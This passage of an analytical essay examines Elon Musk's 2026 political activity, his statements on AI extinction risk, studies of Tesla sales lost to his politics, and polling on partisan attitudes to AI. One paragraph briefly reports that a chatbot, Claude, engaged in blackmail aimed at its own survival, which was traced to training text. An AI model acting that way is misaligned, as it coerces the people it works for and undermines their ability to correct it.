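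Musk and Newsom took opposite sides in the quarrel, but not the sides their records on AI safety would suggest. In 2024 Musk supported SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it. The two names for AI were therefore a misleading guide to who wanted stricter rules.

### The October interview and Musk's silence about Trump

Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, interviewed him for a podcast released on 20 October. Lenta.ru's *Маск назвал искусственный интеллект экзистенциальной угрозой для человечества* (2026) reports that Musk said AI might threaten humanity's existence but that he could not stop it and could only watch or take part. He said he chose to take part because it was more interesting and because he might be able to make the technology safer.

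The second reason is familiar. The first is more candid, but it would be a poor reason to help build something with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone.

His plan for making AI safe was still to have it seek the truth and be curious about the universe. According to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he again cited HAL and said that forcing a model to accept two contradictory claims could drive it mad. He also had a newer worry that a superintelligence might absorb the idea of destroying humanity if the writing it learns from is full of stories in which AI does so. Ekonomist's *Eğer bir simülasyondaysak..." Elon Musk'tan çok konuşulacak yapay zeka ve gelecek senaryoları* reports that he wanted people to put fewer dystopian stories about AI on the internet.

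Some evidence supports this. The Center for AI Safety notes that Anthropic traced blackmail by its chatbot, Claude, to internet text that portrays AI as evil or intent on its own survival, and said it had since eliminated the behaviour. But the argument is awkward for Musk, who has spread such stories for more than a decade and had brought up *Terminator* in court that spring, because taking it seriously would give him a reason to warn people less.

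In the same interview he criticised Trump by name. *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that almost nobody in authority wanted to cut spending, and that "President Trump likes to be liked". Musk regretted staying in government so long and said he should have "gone back and focused on AI a little sooner". He didn't say he should have used his time in government to make AI safer.

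Musk seems never to have corrected Trump in public about AI risk. He said at the All-In Summit, to Isaacson and again in December that AI might do terrible harm, which contradicts Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax. But in the published accounts of these appearances, he doesn't say that Trump is wrong. His attack on Trump's Stargate project in 2025 was about whether the investors had the money.

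Fear of Trump can't fully explain this, since Musk criticised him over the deficit. He may have thought an argument about AI would achieve nothing, or he may have argued in private. Whatever the reason, a Republican who trusted both men never had to choose between them. He could hear Musk call AI dangerous and Trump call the danger a Democratic invention, and assume they were talking about different things.

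### The midterm elections

Musk said in May 2025 that he would spend much less on politics. On New Year's Day 2026 he posted that "America is toast if the radical left wins", according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's $445 Million Midterm Bet Backfires as Democrats Sweep Texas* (2026). By the autumn he was the largest known donor in the midterms. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) reported that he kept a lower profile than in 2024. Trump gave him the National Medal of Science in early October.

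He spent $486 million in all, nearly $200 million more than in 2024. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026) reports that two of the 40 candidates he backed with at least $100,000 won. Democrats took both houses of Congress. At least $215 million went to support Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, who got just under 43 percent of the vote and lost to the Democrat James Talarico.

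Talarico made Musk a campaign issue, accusing him of trying to buy Texas and telling voters that the Senate seat was not Musk's property, according to 444's *Elon Musk minden korábbinál több pénzt költött el a republikánusok győzelmére* (2026). This may have helped, but voters were also angry about prices, the war with Iran and Trump, and Republicans lost in many places where Musk had spent little.

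AI came up in the campaign mainly because of local opposition to data centres, and Musk responded with a joke about putting them in space. His reasons for spending the money were unrelated to extinction risk. He attacked Talarico over immigration, and said after the election that he had wanted Republicans to hold the Senate so that Democrats couldn't win full control of the government in 2029.

The sum is about 35 times the $14 million that Musk and his foundation are recorded as giving to the Future of Life Institute. Such an important donor could have asked Republican candidates to support safety testing, but there is no sign that he did. Instead he tried to help a president who opposed AI regulation keep his majorities against a party in which many politicians wanted more regulation.

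On 18 November he told the New York Times' DealBook Summit that he felt "pretty foolish" about spending so much. Business Today's *‘I’m not MAGA’* reports that he also said "I'm not MAGA" and called himself "ideologically quite moderate". In 2024 he had called himself "dark gothic MAGA". He had finished spending almost half a billion dollars on Republicans two weeks before the summit, so a Democrat would have reason to doubt that he had changed.

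### The December interview

Musk gave another long interview on 1 December, to Liel Leibovitz of the Jewish magazine Tablet. He said that a superintelligence that went wrong and destroyed everyone, or nearly everyone, would set civilisation back, and that the chance of this was "not zero", according to RIA Novosti's *Человечество может оказаться под угрозой из-за развития ИИ, заявил Маск* (2026). He listed this risk alongside nuclear war and natural disasters, much as Hassabis had done for him in 2012. He still used both names, and predicted that somebody would end up worshipping "AI or SI".

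Musk suggested that humans might survive as a safeguard. As IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026) explains the idea, digital minds might turn out to be fragile, while people have proved resilient on Earth, so an AI would have a reason to keep them as a backup. This gives the AI a more practical motive than finding people interesting. But a superintelligence could presumably build a sturdier backup, and even a human one wouldn't require eight billion people.

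The larger change was in what he wanted AI to value. In 2023 he had argued against giving an AI an explicit morality, in case it flipped to the opposite. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) reports that he now wanted to "imbue AI" with American values, meaning freedom of action and thought, self-expression and a society based on merit. Most Democrats would accept nearly all of these values, but they might have been less comfortable with his argument later in the interview that a country needs a common ancestry or culture and that nobody would die in the trenches for a "multicultural economic zone".

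## What Musk's politics did to voters' views of Tesla and his other companies

Musk's politics turned Democrats against him, won over most Republicans, and drove away Tesla customers. Tesla is the best-measured case of his politics changing how people see something associated with him, because car registrations record what people bought, not just what they told pollsters.

### How each party came to see Musk

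In August 2021 about half the voters in each party had no strong view of Musk, according to NBC News polls cited in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025). By March 2025 hardly anyone was neutral. The Dispatch (2025) published figures from a differently worded spring 2022 poll, so each row below is comparable only with the other row from the same source.

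| Poll | Democrats, favourable / unfavourable | Republicans, favourable / unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News, August 2021 | 21% / 28% | 30% / 17% |
| The Dispatch, April 2022 | 31% / 37% | 63% / 11% |
| The Dispatch, May 2022 | 24% / 51% | 64% / 13% |
| NBC News, March 2025 | 4% / 92% | 75% / 11% |

Democrats soured on Musk quickly in the spring of 2022, around the time he agreed to buy Twitter and said he would vote Republican, while Republicans' views barely changed. This fits Nicholson's finding that a politician's name mainly puts off voters in the other party. Over the longer period, though, Republicans warmed to Musk a great deal.

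Republicans' goodwill toward Musk depended partly on Trump, though most still liked him after the two men fought publicly. The Hill's *Musk favorability among Republicans drops after Trump feud* reports that within a week in June 2025, the share of Republicans who viewed Musk favourably fell from 76 to 67 percent, and the share who viewed him unfavourably rose from 18 to 28 percent.

He has become less popular since then. In January 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38 percent of Americans viewed him favourably and 58 percent unfavourably, compared with 42 and 54 percent a year earlier. In early March 2026 the polling average in Silver Bulletin's *How popular is Elon Musk?* put his net rating (favourable minus unfavourable) at −18.6, down from −7.9 a year earlier. Individual polls vary a lot, and two recent ones in that average were −6 and −27. These totals don't show which party's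 voters changed their minds, but so few Democrats still liked Musk a year earlier that much of the drop probably came from Republicans and independents.

### Tesla sales in Democratic and Republican counties

Gillingham and his three co-authors at Yale tried to estimate how many sales Tesla had lost because of Musk's politics. Its American sales levelled off after mid-2022 while sales of hybrids and other electric cars kept rising. Ageing models or better competitors could have caused that, but they should reduce sales to buyers of both parties, whereas Musk's politics should mainly put off Democrats. The economists therefore compared places that vote differently.

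They used monthly registrations of new electric cars and hybrids in each American county from March 2020, when Tesla's Model Y went on sale, to April 2025. They measured a county's politics by the Democratic share of its two-party vote, averaged over the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections.

Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences. Suppose monthly Tesla purchases per 10,000 vehicles on the road fall from 10 to 8 in a Democratic county and rise from 4 to 5 in a Republican one. The changes are -2 and +1, so they differ by 3. If purchases would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both counties, that difference measures the effect of whatever influenced them differently.

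With thousands of counties and 62 months, the comparison becomes an equation:

Yᵢₜ = Σₜ βₜ (Dshareᵢ × monthₜ) + ηᵢ + μₛₜ + εᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is the number of new Teslas per 10,000 registered vehicles in county i in month t, and Dshareᵢ is the county's Democratic share of the vote. The main coefficient, βₜ, measures how much Yᵢₜ has changed in an entirely Democratic county, relative to an entirely Republican one, since October 2022, when Musk completed the Twitter purchase. ηᵢ accounts for permanent features of a county, such as its wealth, and μₛₜ accounts for anything that affects a whole state in a given month, such as a new subsidy. εᵢₜ is unexplained variation.

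This simple version couldn't reliably measure the size of Musk's effect. It assumes that Tesla adoption had been growing at the same rate in Democratic and Republican counties, but until October 2022 it was growing faster in Democratic ones. The trend then reversed, which the economists took as a sign that Musk had an effect. They used two other methods to measure its size.

One method assumes the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line. The table shows how much the gap in monthly registrations between an all-Democratic and an all-Republican county changed each month, per 10,000 vehicles.

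| | Up to October 2022 | After October 2022 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +0.147 | −0.048 | −0.195 |
| Other electric cars and hybrids | +0.171 | +0.361 | +0.191 |

In a county with 100,000 vehicles where 60 percent of people vote Democratic, Tesla would have lost about one sale in the first month because of Musk (0.195 × 10 × 0.6 = 1.17). The monthly loss grows by that amount each month, reaching about 35 cars in April 2025 and totaling about 544 over the 30 months. Rivals picked up almost exactly the number of sales Tesla lost.

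The other method, a triple difference, doesn't need the straight-line assumption. It uses the difference between Tesla's registrations and its rivals' instead of Tesla's alone. A growing taste for electric cars among Democrats largely cancels out, because it raises both figures. Before October 2022, this difference did follow roughly parallel paths in Democratic and Republican counties. Afterwards it fell in the Democratic ones, apparently faster in late 2024, when Musk was campaigning for Trump. A buyer who switches from Tesla to a rival reduces the difference by two cars, so the economists halved the result.

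The straight-line method gives 1.024 million lost Tesla sales from October 2022 to April 2025, and the triple difference gives 1.255 million. Gillingham and colleagues express these losses as 67 and 83 percent of actual sales, which implies that Tesla sold about 1.5 million cars (1.255 million divided by 0.83) and would have sold between 2.5 and 2.8 million without Musk's politics. Tesla therefore lost about 45 percent of the sales it would otherwise have made, or 40 percent on the lower estimate. The effect grew over time, and by early 2025 Tesla would have been selling about two and a half times as many cars a month without it.

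Rivals gained about as many sales as Tesla lost, but that was only 17 to 22 percent of the nearly 6 million electric cars and hybrids they sold over the period.

### How far to trust the estimate

Comparing Democrats with Republicans can't by itself separate the Democratic buyers Tesla lost from the Republican buyers it gained. The economists assumed that Musk had no effect on Republican buyers, then checked this against a YouGov poll from March 2025. In that poll, 71 percent of Democratic voters said Musk was at least part of the reason they didn't have a Tesla or wouldn't consider one, while 2 percent gave him as a reason to have or consider one. Among Republican voters, the figures were 7 and 3 percent. The economists wrote that he pushed more Republicans towards Teslas than away, but their own figures show the opposite. The correction is small either way, as the main estimate could be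 8 percent too low or 5 percent too high.

Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) reports that industry analysts doubted the size of the effect. Tesla sold about 671,000 cars in the United States in 2023, its best year there, but the study implies that it would have averaged around a million a year without the effect. Gillingham replied that Tesla had planned for even more and was still expanding production when sales flattened. That shows Tesla could have built a million cars a year, but not that Americans would have bought that many.

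The ordinary causes of Tesla's decline are a harder problem for the study. CleanTechnica's *Study Showing Elon Musk Politics Cost Tesla 1 Million Sales Is Wrong* (2025) lists an outdated lineup, growing competition and the possibility that most people who wanted a Tesla already had one. (Despite the headline, its writer thinks the estimate sounds about right.) The study rules these causes out only if they affected Democratic and Republican areas alike, and they may not have. Democratic counties had bought the most Teslas, so they would have run out of new customers first. Rivals could also expect to sell the most electric cars there. Both would reduce Tesla's sales and raise its rivals' in those counties, just as Musk's politics would.

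Musk's campaigning explains the faster decline in late 2024 better than market saturation does. The study may also miss some early losses, because it assumes he had no effect before October 2022, and Democrats had already turned against him that May. But it is a working paper that had not been peer-reviewed when it came out, and its conclusion that Musk drove Democrats away is much more reliable than its estimate of how many sales Tesla lost.

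The best support for that conclusion comes from Germany. In December 2024 Musk endorsed the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), writing on X that "only the AfD can save Germany". *Political Identity and Consumer Behaviour* (Buggle, Butschek and Tenschert, 2026) compared Tesla registrations across 400 German districts. This was a cleaner test than the Twitter purchase because the endorsement was sudden and openly political, and sales in left-leaning and right-leaning districts had moved in parallel until then. Afterwards, sales in the districts where the AfD was strongest rose by 30 percent relative to the others, or about two cars a month per district.

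Musk may have won some customers on the German right, but he lost many more elsewhere. Buggle and colleagues estimate that Tesla sold about 13,000 fewer cars in the first half of 2025 than it otherwise would have, a fall of 63 percent. They consider this figure only suggestive because they had to base the comparison on other brands' sales. If every lost customer bought one of those brands, the true loss was half as large.

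Buyers often forget a chief executive's politics. Buggle and colleagues cite research on an American food company whose head endorsed Trump. The endorsement raised sales in Republican counties only temporarily. The effect of Musk's politics on Tesla has lasted longer, perhaps because he kept reminding people of them. In a July 2026 European Union survey reported by InsideEVs, 39 percent said Musk had worsened their view of Tesla and 13 percent said he had improved it.

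### Whether the damage stopped at Tesla

Republicans and Democrats also disagreed about Musk's companies. In the 2025 Axios Harris Poll 100, which scores the reputations of well-known companies, Republicans rated Tesla 32.3 points higher than Democrats did, X 29.5 points higher and SpaceX 28.7 points higher. Only the Trump Organization had a larger gap than Tesla, at 45.3 points. Among companies that Democrats rated higher, Ben & Jerry's had the largest gap, at 16.4 points.

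Democrats could dislike X because of what they read there. SpaceX is better evidence of Musk's own effect. It launches rockets, which neither party objects to, so Musk is the most obvious reason for the partisan gap in views of the company.

American sales figures suggest that Musk's politics hurt Tesla without much reducing demand for electric and hybrid cars. For nearly every Tesla that people in Democratic areas didn't buy, they bought a rival's electric or hybrid car. If AI extinction risk worked the same way, Democrats would stop listening to Musk but keep worrying about AI.

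But the product type in that comparison includes ordinary hybrids, which run on petrol. In California, the economists counted only cars that could qualify for the state's zero-emission target and found almost no switching from Tesla to its rivals. Former Tesla customers there seem to have bought conventional hybrids or other cars that didn't qualify. This result is less reliable than the national one. It implies that, without Musk's politics, Californians would have bought 139,700 more qualifying cars in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as many as Tesla sold nationwide in an average quarter of the study period.

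Buggle and colleagues found no measurable switch to other electric brands in Germany either. But the average district registered only about six new Teslas a month, so a few people switching would be hard to detect.

A survey experiment tested more directly whether dislike of Musk spread to electric cars. *Elon Musk's political persona linked to waning interest in Teslas among liberals* (Petrova, 2025) describes four surveys that Alexandra Flores of Williams College and her colleagues ran between November 2023 and March 2025, each with 500 to 700 people. The researchers asked a random half of respondents how likely they were to buy an "electric vehicle" next time, and asked the other half the same about a "Tesla". Conservatives didn't want either, whatever they thought of Musk. Liberals liked electric cars but not Teslas, and the difference grew as Musk moved right.

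Liberals also became less interested in electric cars of any brand, though this decline was smaller. Flores suspects that Musk had become "so synonymous with EVs" in America that he reduced interest in electric cars generally, Carscoops reports. Random assignment supports the comparison between Teslas and electric cars, but it doesn't explain why interest in electric cars fell over time. Prices or worries about charging could have contributed.

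Echelon Insights' *The New Politics of American Business* suggests something similar, on weaker evidence. In January 2026 the polling firm asked 1,029 voters about companies in 13 industries. Kamala Harris's voters gave solar companies a net rating of +80 and electric-vehicle companies +29, while Trump's voters gave them +25 and −10. The gap between the two industries was 51 points among Harris voters and 35 among Trump voters, and Echelon thought the larger gap was "likely due to Elon Musk's political activism".

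That is a guess, and the survey also contains evidence against it. The drop was 62 points among people over 65, which Echelon attributes to their attachment to petrol cars. Echelon also sorted voters into seven groups by their opinions of industries. The most Democratic group, which backed Harris by 82 points, rated electric-vehicle companies at +82. An older group that split almost evenly between Harris and Trump rated solar at +74 and electric vehicles at −76. Some of the Harris voters who were less favourable to electric cars may therefore have been old and cautious. The question was also about companies, so a Democrat who thought of Tesla could give a low score without disliking electric cars.

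Dislike of Musk probably did spread to electric cars, but much less than it hurt Tesla.

### Why a belief about AI may behave differently

People who reject Tesla but still need a car will usually buy one from another company, and plenty of companies sell electric cars. But voters who reject Musk's warning about AI don't need another warning, so they can stop thinking about extinction without giving anything up.

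A voter who has turned against Musk but knows that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are also worried about AI can listen to them instead, much as a driver can switch from Tesla to another brand. But few voters could name either man. For someone who has heard the warning only from Musk, rejecting him is nearly the same as rejecting the warning.

A Democrat who dislikes Musk may also struggle to find an AI company run by someone on her own side. By October 2026, voters of both parties assumed most top technology bosses were conservative, according to California Political Review's *The tech industry has officially become Republican-coded* (2026). Her dislike of Musk could therefore spread to the rest of the AI industry more easily than it spread to other carmakers.

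Trust in Musk also matters more when he warns about AI than when he sells cars. A buyer can test-drive a Tesla and check its range whatever she thinks of him, but she has no way to test whether AI will kill everyone, so she has to judge that claim partly by who makes it.

In other ways a belief should be harder to damage than a car brand. Buying a Tesla gives Musk's company money, and the neighbours can see the car. Some American owners have bumper stickers saying they bought the car before they knew Elon was crazy. Worrying about AI doesn't make Musk richer, and nobody can see it, so a Democrat has less reason to stop.

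The German researchers also found that owners in left-leaning districts did not put noticeably more used Teslas up for sale after Musk endorsed the AfD. They argue that selling a car is a nuisance and usually means losing something useful, so people have to dislike Musk far more to sell a Tesla than to avoid buying one. Beliefs may work similarly, so Musk's politics could keep some Democrats from starting to worry about AI without making those who already worry stop.

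## Whether Musk changed how Democrats and Republicans see AI risk

In surveys since 2025, Democrats have worried about AI about as much as Republicans or somewhat more. If Musk's politics had turned Democrats against his warning the way they turned them against Tesla, Democrats would now be the less worried party. Republicans were more worried than Democrats while Joe Biden was president, but their worry had eased by the middle of 2025, after Musk helped Trump return to office. AI became more partisan in these years, but mostly in the opposite direction from the one Musk's warnings should have produced.

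Pollsters have asked about belief in the danger, worry, trust and regulation, and the answers don't always move together.

### Belief that AI could end humanity

The earliest useful figure comes from a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters that began in July 2023, six days after Musk announced xAI. The poll was for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll*, three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans believed that AI could eventually threaten human existence. That statement was easy to accept because "could eventually" is a weak claim.

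In April 2025, when Musk was still in government, a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll found that 60 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*).

The newest comparable question with results by party comes from a YouGov survey that began in February 2026. YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that a technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth. Among Democrats, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 37 percent of Republicans. The question didn't name AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

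The three questions are too different to show that belief in the danger has fallen from 75 percent to about 40. The partisan gap is safer to compare, since Democrats and Republicans in each survey answered the same question. Democrats were as worried as Republicans in 2023, 7 points more worried in 2025 and 9 points more worried in 2026. Chance could account for some of the widening. If about 350 people from each party took part in 2023, chance could have hidden a real gap of six points in that poll. But the 2026 survey had around 700 from each party, and chance would rarely produce a nine-point gap in a sample that large.

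Another survey found almost no difference between the parties. In October 2025, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked 2,519 adults how risky AI will be for society. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) report that 48.7 percent of Democrats and 47.0 percent of Republicans chose one of the two highest answers out of five. Respondents could have been thinking of lost jobs or fake news, so this is a weaker measure of belief in extinction. Still, Republicans aren't ahead on any of these questions, and they should be ahead on at least one if the warning had become right-coded among voters.

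### Worry about AI and support for developing it

Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited in Pew's June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it. The share of Democrats who were more concerned had risen from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023. Republicans had been the more concerned party every year until 2025, and their share had reached 59 percent in 2023.

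The two parties therefore moved 14 points relative to each other in two years, but the national figure barely changed because Republicans became less concerned while Democrats became more concerned. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern among all adults was 52 percent in 2023, 51 in 2024, 50 in 2025 and 52 in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 people.

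By 2026 the two parties differed mainly in the strength of their concern about AI. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll telephone survey of 1,397 adults conducted in March, found that 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI. Adding those who were "somewhat concerned" brings the totals to 89 and 78 percent.

The best evidence on timing comes from a survey that Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, runs and pays for himself. Since 18 April 2024, his automated system has recruited 11 Americans a day from Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money. They rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a seven-point scale, which he converts to numbers from −3 to +3. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered (Jones 2026, *Support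 for AI Development*).

Average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30, so Americans in his sample were still slightly in favour. Jones fitted two straight lines to the daily averages and estimated from the data where they met. On this fit, support rose by about 0.41 points a year until April 2025 and then fell by about 0.98 a year. He dates the turn to 18 April 2025, with a standard error of 19 days, so it probably came between mid-March and late May.

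The parties switched places before that, with average Republican support higher than Democratic support from December 2024 onwards. Jones surveyed eleven people a day, or about 330 a month, with perhaps a hundred or so from each party, so the switch could have come a month or two earlier or later. People on Prolific also aren't a perfect sample of the country. But Jones asked the same question in the same way throughout, so his dates are more useful than a comparison between unrelated polls.

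Jones says he can only speculate about why Republican support overtook Democratic support, but he suggests three possible reasons. The growing commercial use of AI may have appealed to Republicans, Musk's growing association with AI may have worried Democrats, or people may see more to gain from a new technology when their own party is about to take power.

### Trust in the companies and the government

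In the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, Republicans gave OpenAI a reputation score 12 points higher than Democrats did. Two years earlier the difference was 1 point, Axios reports. The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) also lists TikTok, Nvidia, Meta and X among the AI-related companies with widening partisan gaps. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point. Forty-four percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year.

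Pew Research Center found a similar change in confidence. The table, from its *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), shows the share of each party with little or no confidence in two groups. The later figures come from a February survey of 5,119 adults.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The U.S. government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% |
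| | 2026 | 74% | 61% |
| U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% |
| | 2026 | 65% | 53% |

Some of the change in confidence in government had happened by March 2025, two months into Trump's term. Anderson and Bishop report that 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats then trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats, 54 percent, trusted the European Union to do so.

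### Support for regulation

Majorities of both parties want more regulation of AI, but the partisan gap depends heavily on what pollsters ask. *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, found that 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, up from 77 and 53 percent in spring. In May, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether AI rules should give priority to protecting the public or promoting innovation. In *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026), 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans chose protecting the public. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which sponsored the 2023 poll, found about the same agreement on guardrails in June.

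| What respondents said | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University Poll | 88% | 59% | 29 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| The government should regulate AI strictly | Eichen and colleagues | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| Protecting the public should come before innovation | Balara | 83% | 77% | 6 |
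| AI needs guardrails | Cawley | 82% | 77% | 5 |

In the first two questions, respondents grade the government, which in 2026 meant Trump's, while the last two are about what they want. A Republican who wants strict rules but likes Trump may hesitate to say that Trump's government has failed, and a Democrat doesn't have that conflict. The large gaps are therefore partly about Trump, and a pollster who used only the first two questions would exaggerate how much the parties disagree about AI.

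Eichen and colleagues found that party made no significant difference to support for strict regulation once they controlled for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. But ideology and party overlap so much that controlling for ideology also removes most of the difference between the parties, so the result is weaker evidence of bipartisan agreement than it seems.

Republicans and Democrats disagree about foreign cooperation. In the Fox News poll, 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act alone. This matters for extinction risk because a halt that covered only American companies would leave everyone else free to continue.

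Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. In an April Fox News (2026) poll, 51 percent of voters said Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent said Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error. In its spring survey, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on various issues. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that Democrats and Republicans were 65 points apart on AI, compared with 75 on immigration and 76 on inflation. The gap on AI was the smallest of any issue tested, but still very large. People who have barely thought about AI policy can answer such a question based on which candidate they prefer.

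Nearly all these figures predate September 2026, when Trump called the danger a hoax. The exception is that month's Politico poll, in which Democrats and Republicans differed more over a pause than over the danger.

### What each explanation predicts

Musk warns about AI, but he also builds it and helped elect Trump. These roles probably affected voters' views of AI risk differently, though the effects could be too small to notice beside the influence of other politicians.

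| Explanation | Democrats should become | Republicans should become | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk as a warner | less worried about AI | more worried, or stay the same | from spring 2022, and more strongly from summer 2024 |
| Musk as an AI builder and Trump's ally | cooler towards AI and its makers, above all his own company | warmer, or stay the same | from summer 2024 |
| The party in power | more worried and less trusting | less worried and more trusting | around Trump's victory in November 2024 |
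| Cues from other leaders | closer to what Democratic politicians say | closer to Trump, or to the populists who oppose him on AI | after those leaders speak |
| No partisan influence | the same as Republicans | the same as Democrats | whenever AI itself changes |

The last explanation fits the early years well, since concern among all adults rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, when many people were using ChatGPT for the first time. But it can't explain why the parties then moved in opposite directions.

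### Musk as a warner

Opinion in both parties moved in the opposite direction from what this explanation would predict. In Pew's surveys, Democratic concern rose by 20 points between 2021 and 2025, as Democrats came to strongly dislike Musk. Republican concern fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, when he was most useful to their party. Pew asked about AI in daily life rather than extinction, but in surveys that asked about the end of humanity, Democrats were also at least as concerned as Republicans.

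Musk's change of side could still have made Democrats less worried than they would otherwise have been. If Democratic concern would have reached 55 percent by 2025 had he stayed out of politics, for example, then he lowered it by four points, and Pew would still have recorded a rise. The surveys rule out only an effect large enough to outweigh everything that was making Democrats more worried.

It is a little surprising that Musk didn't have a larger effect, because most people who believe AI could cause human extinction hold that belief lightly. *NEW POLL* (Jain 2026) reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought in the early summer of 2026 that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. People who expect extinction but care more about grocery prices haven't thought very hard about extinction, and a cue from a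 politician they hate should easily change their minds. Perhaps they never connected the idea with Musk because they already knew it from the Terminator films. One man in Jones's survey explained his opposition to AI with "Do you want Skynet?", referring to the machine network in those films.

### Musk as an AI builder and Trump's ally

The second explanation fits the evidence better, because Democrats did become less favourable towards AI companies and the timing is about right. Jones dates the crossover to December 2024, five months after Musk endorsed Trump and one month after the election. In Quinnipiac's polling, 54 percent of Democrats also said the people and organisations leading AI development don't represent their interests, compared with 35 percent of Republicans. Some of those Democrats must have been thinking of Musk, among others, though Quinnipiac didn't ask whom they had in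 mind.

But OpenAI is an odd example of the effect. Its reputation became 11 points more Republican in two years, even though Musk had been suing it since 2024 and telling conservatives that Sam Altman couldn't be trusted. If voters took their view of OpenAI from Musk, Republicans should have turned against it, and Democrats might have liked it more because he opposed it. Trump had stood beside Altman to announce the Stargate project in January 2025, and Republicans seem to have paid more attention to that than to Musk's complaints.

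Few voters know the name of Musk's AI company. In March 2026, researchers at Caltech showed 2,187 registered voters a list of technology companies and asked which ones they had heard of. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey 2026) reports that 74 percent had heard of OpenAI, 47 percent of Anthropic and 15 percent of xAI, with no substantial difference between the parties on xAI. Almost 2 percent claimed to have heard of Moros, a company the researchers had made up. The list didn't include Grok, so some people who knew the chatbot but not its maker would not have selected xAI. Even so, Musk was far less central to AI in voters' minds than he was to electric cars. His effect on electric cars in general was much smaller than his effect on Tesla, so any effect on AI in general should be smaller still.

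The later dates don't support this explanation either. Democrats were angriest at Musk in early 2025, when his team was firing federal workers, yet overall support for AI in Jones's survey was still rising then. It fell faster and for longer after he left government. Democratic support could still have been falling in those early months if Republican support was rising faster. In 2026 the Harris Poll listed Tesla among the companies whose reputations had improved most, while the gaps for AI companies were still widening. If dislike of Musk had caused both Tesla's poor reputation and those gaps, they should have eased together, unless Tesla's recovery came mostly from Republicans.

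Musk probably put some Democrats off AI. He was the most prominent technology executive in Trump's campaign, which could have led some Democrats to see the whole industry as allied with Trump. But photographs of other technology executives with Trump would have given them the same impression, so it is hard to say how much of the change in their views Musk caused.

### Trump and the party in power

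The party in power explains more of the figures than Musk does. Under Biden, Republicans worried more about AI than Democrats did and trusted the government less to regulate it. Under Trump, Republicans became less worried, and Democrats became the less trusting party. The share of Democrats who lacked confidence in the government rose by 20 points in two years, roughly what one would expect if people are less willing to trust a president they dislike with a dangerous technology.

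This also accounts for the timing of the crossover Jones found, which came the month after the election, before Trump had taken office or done anything about AI. People who knew their party was about to take power may already have felt differently about what would happen next. Jones proposes this as a hypothesis for further study. If it is right, the parties should change places again if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028.

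Because AI companies aren't elected, the explanation applies to them only if voters see them as Trump's partners, which many were trying to be. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, told Axios that AI firms had all "shifted to the right" except Anthropic. That exception is expected, since Anthropic angered the administration early in 2026 by refusing to lift safeguards that stop its technology from being used for mass domestic surveillance or for developing autonomous weapons, a dispute that drew in the Pentagon.

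Trump's supporters don't always follow him, though. Annenberg found that Republican opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's own area rose from 39 to 54 percent between two surveys about four months apart, while Trump was trying to speed up data centre construction. People evidently form their own opinions when AI means a noisy building and a higher electricity bill. The share of Republicans who thought his government had done too little about AI also rose by 5 points, but with about 500 Republicans in each survey, that could be chance.

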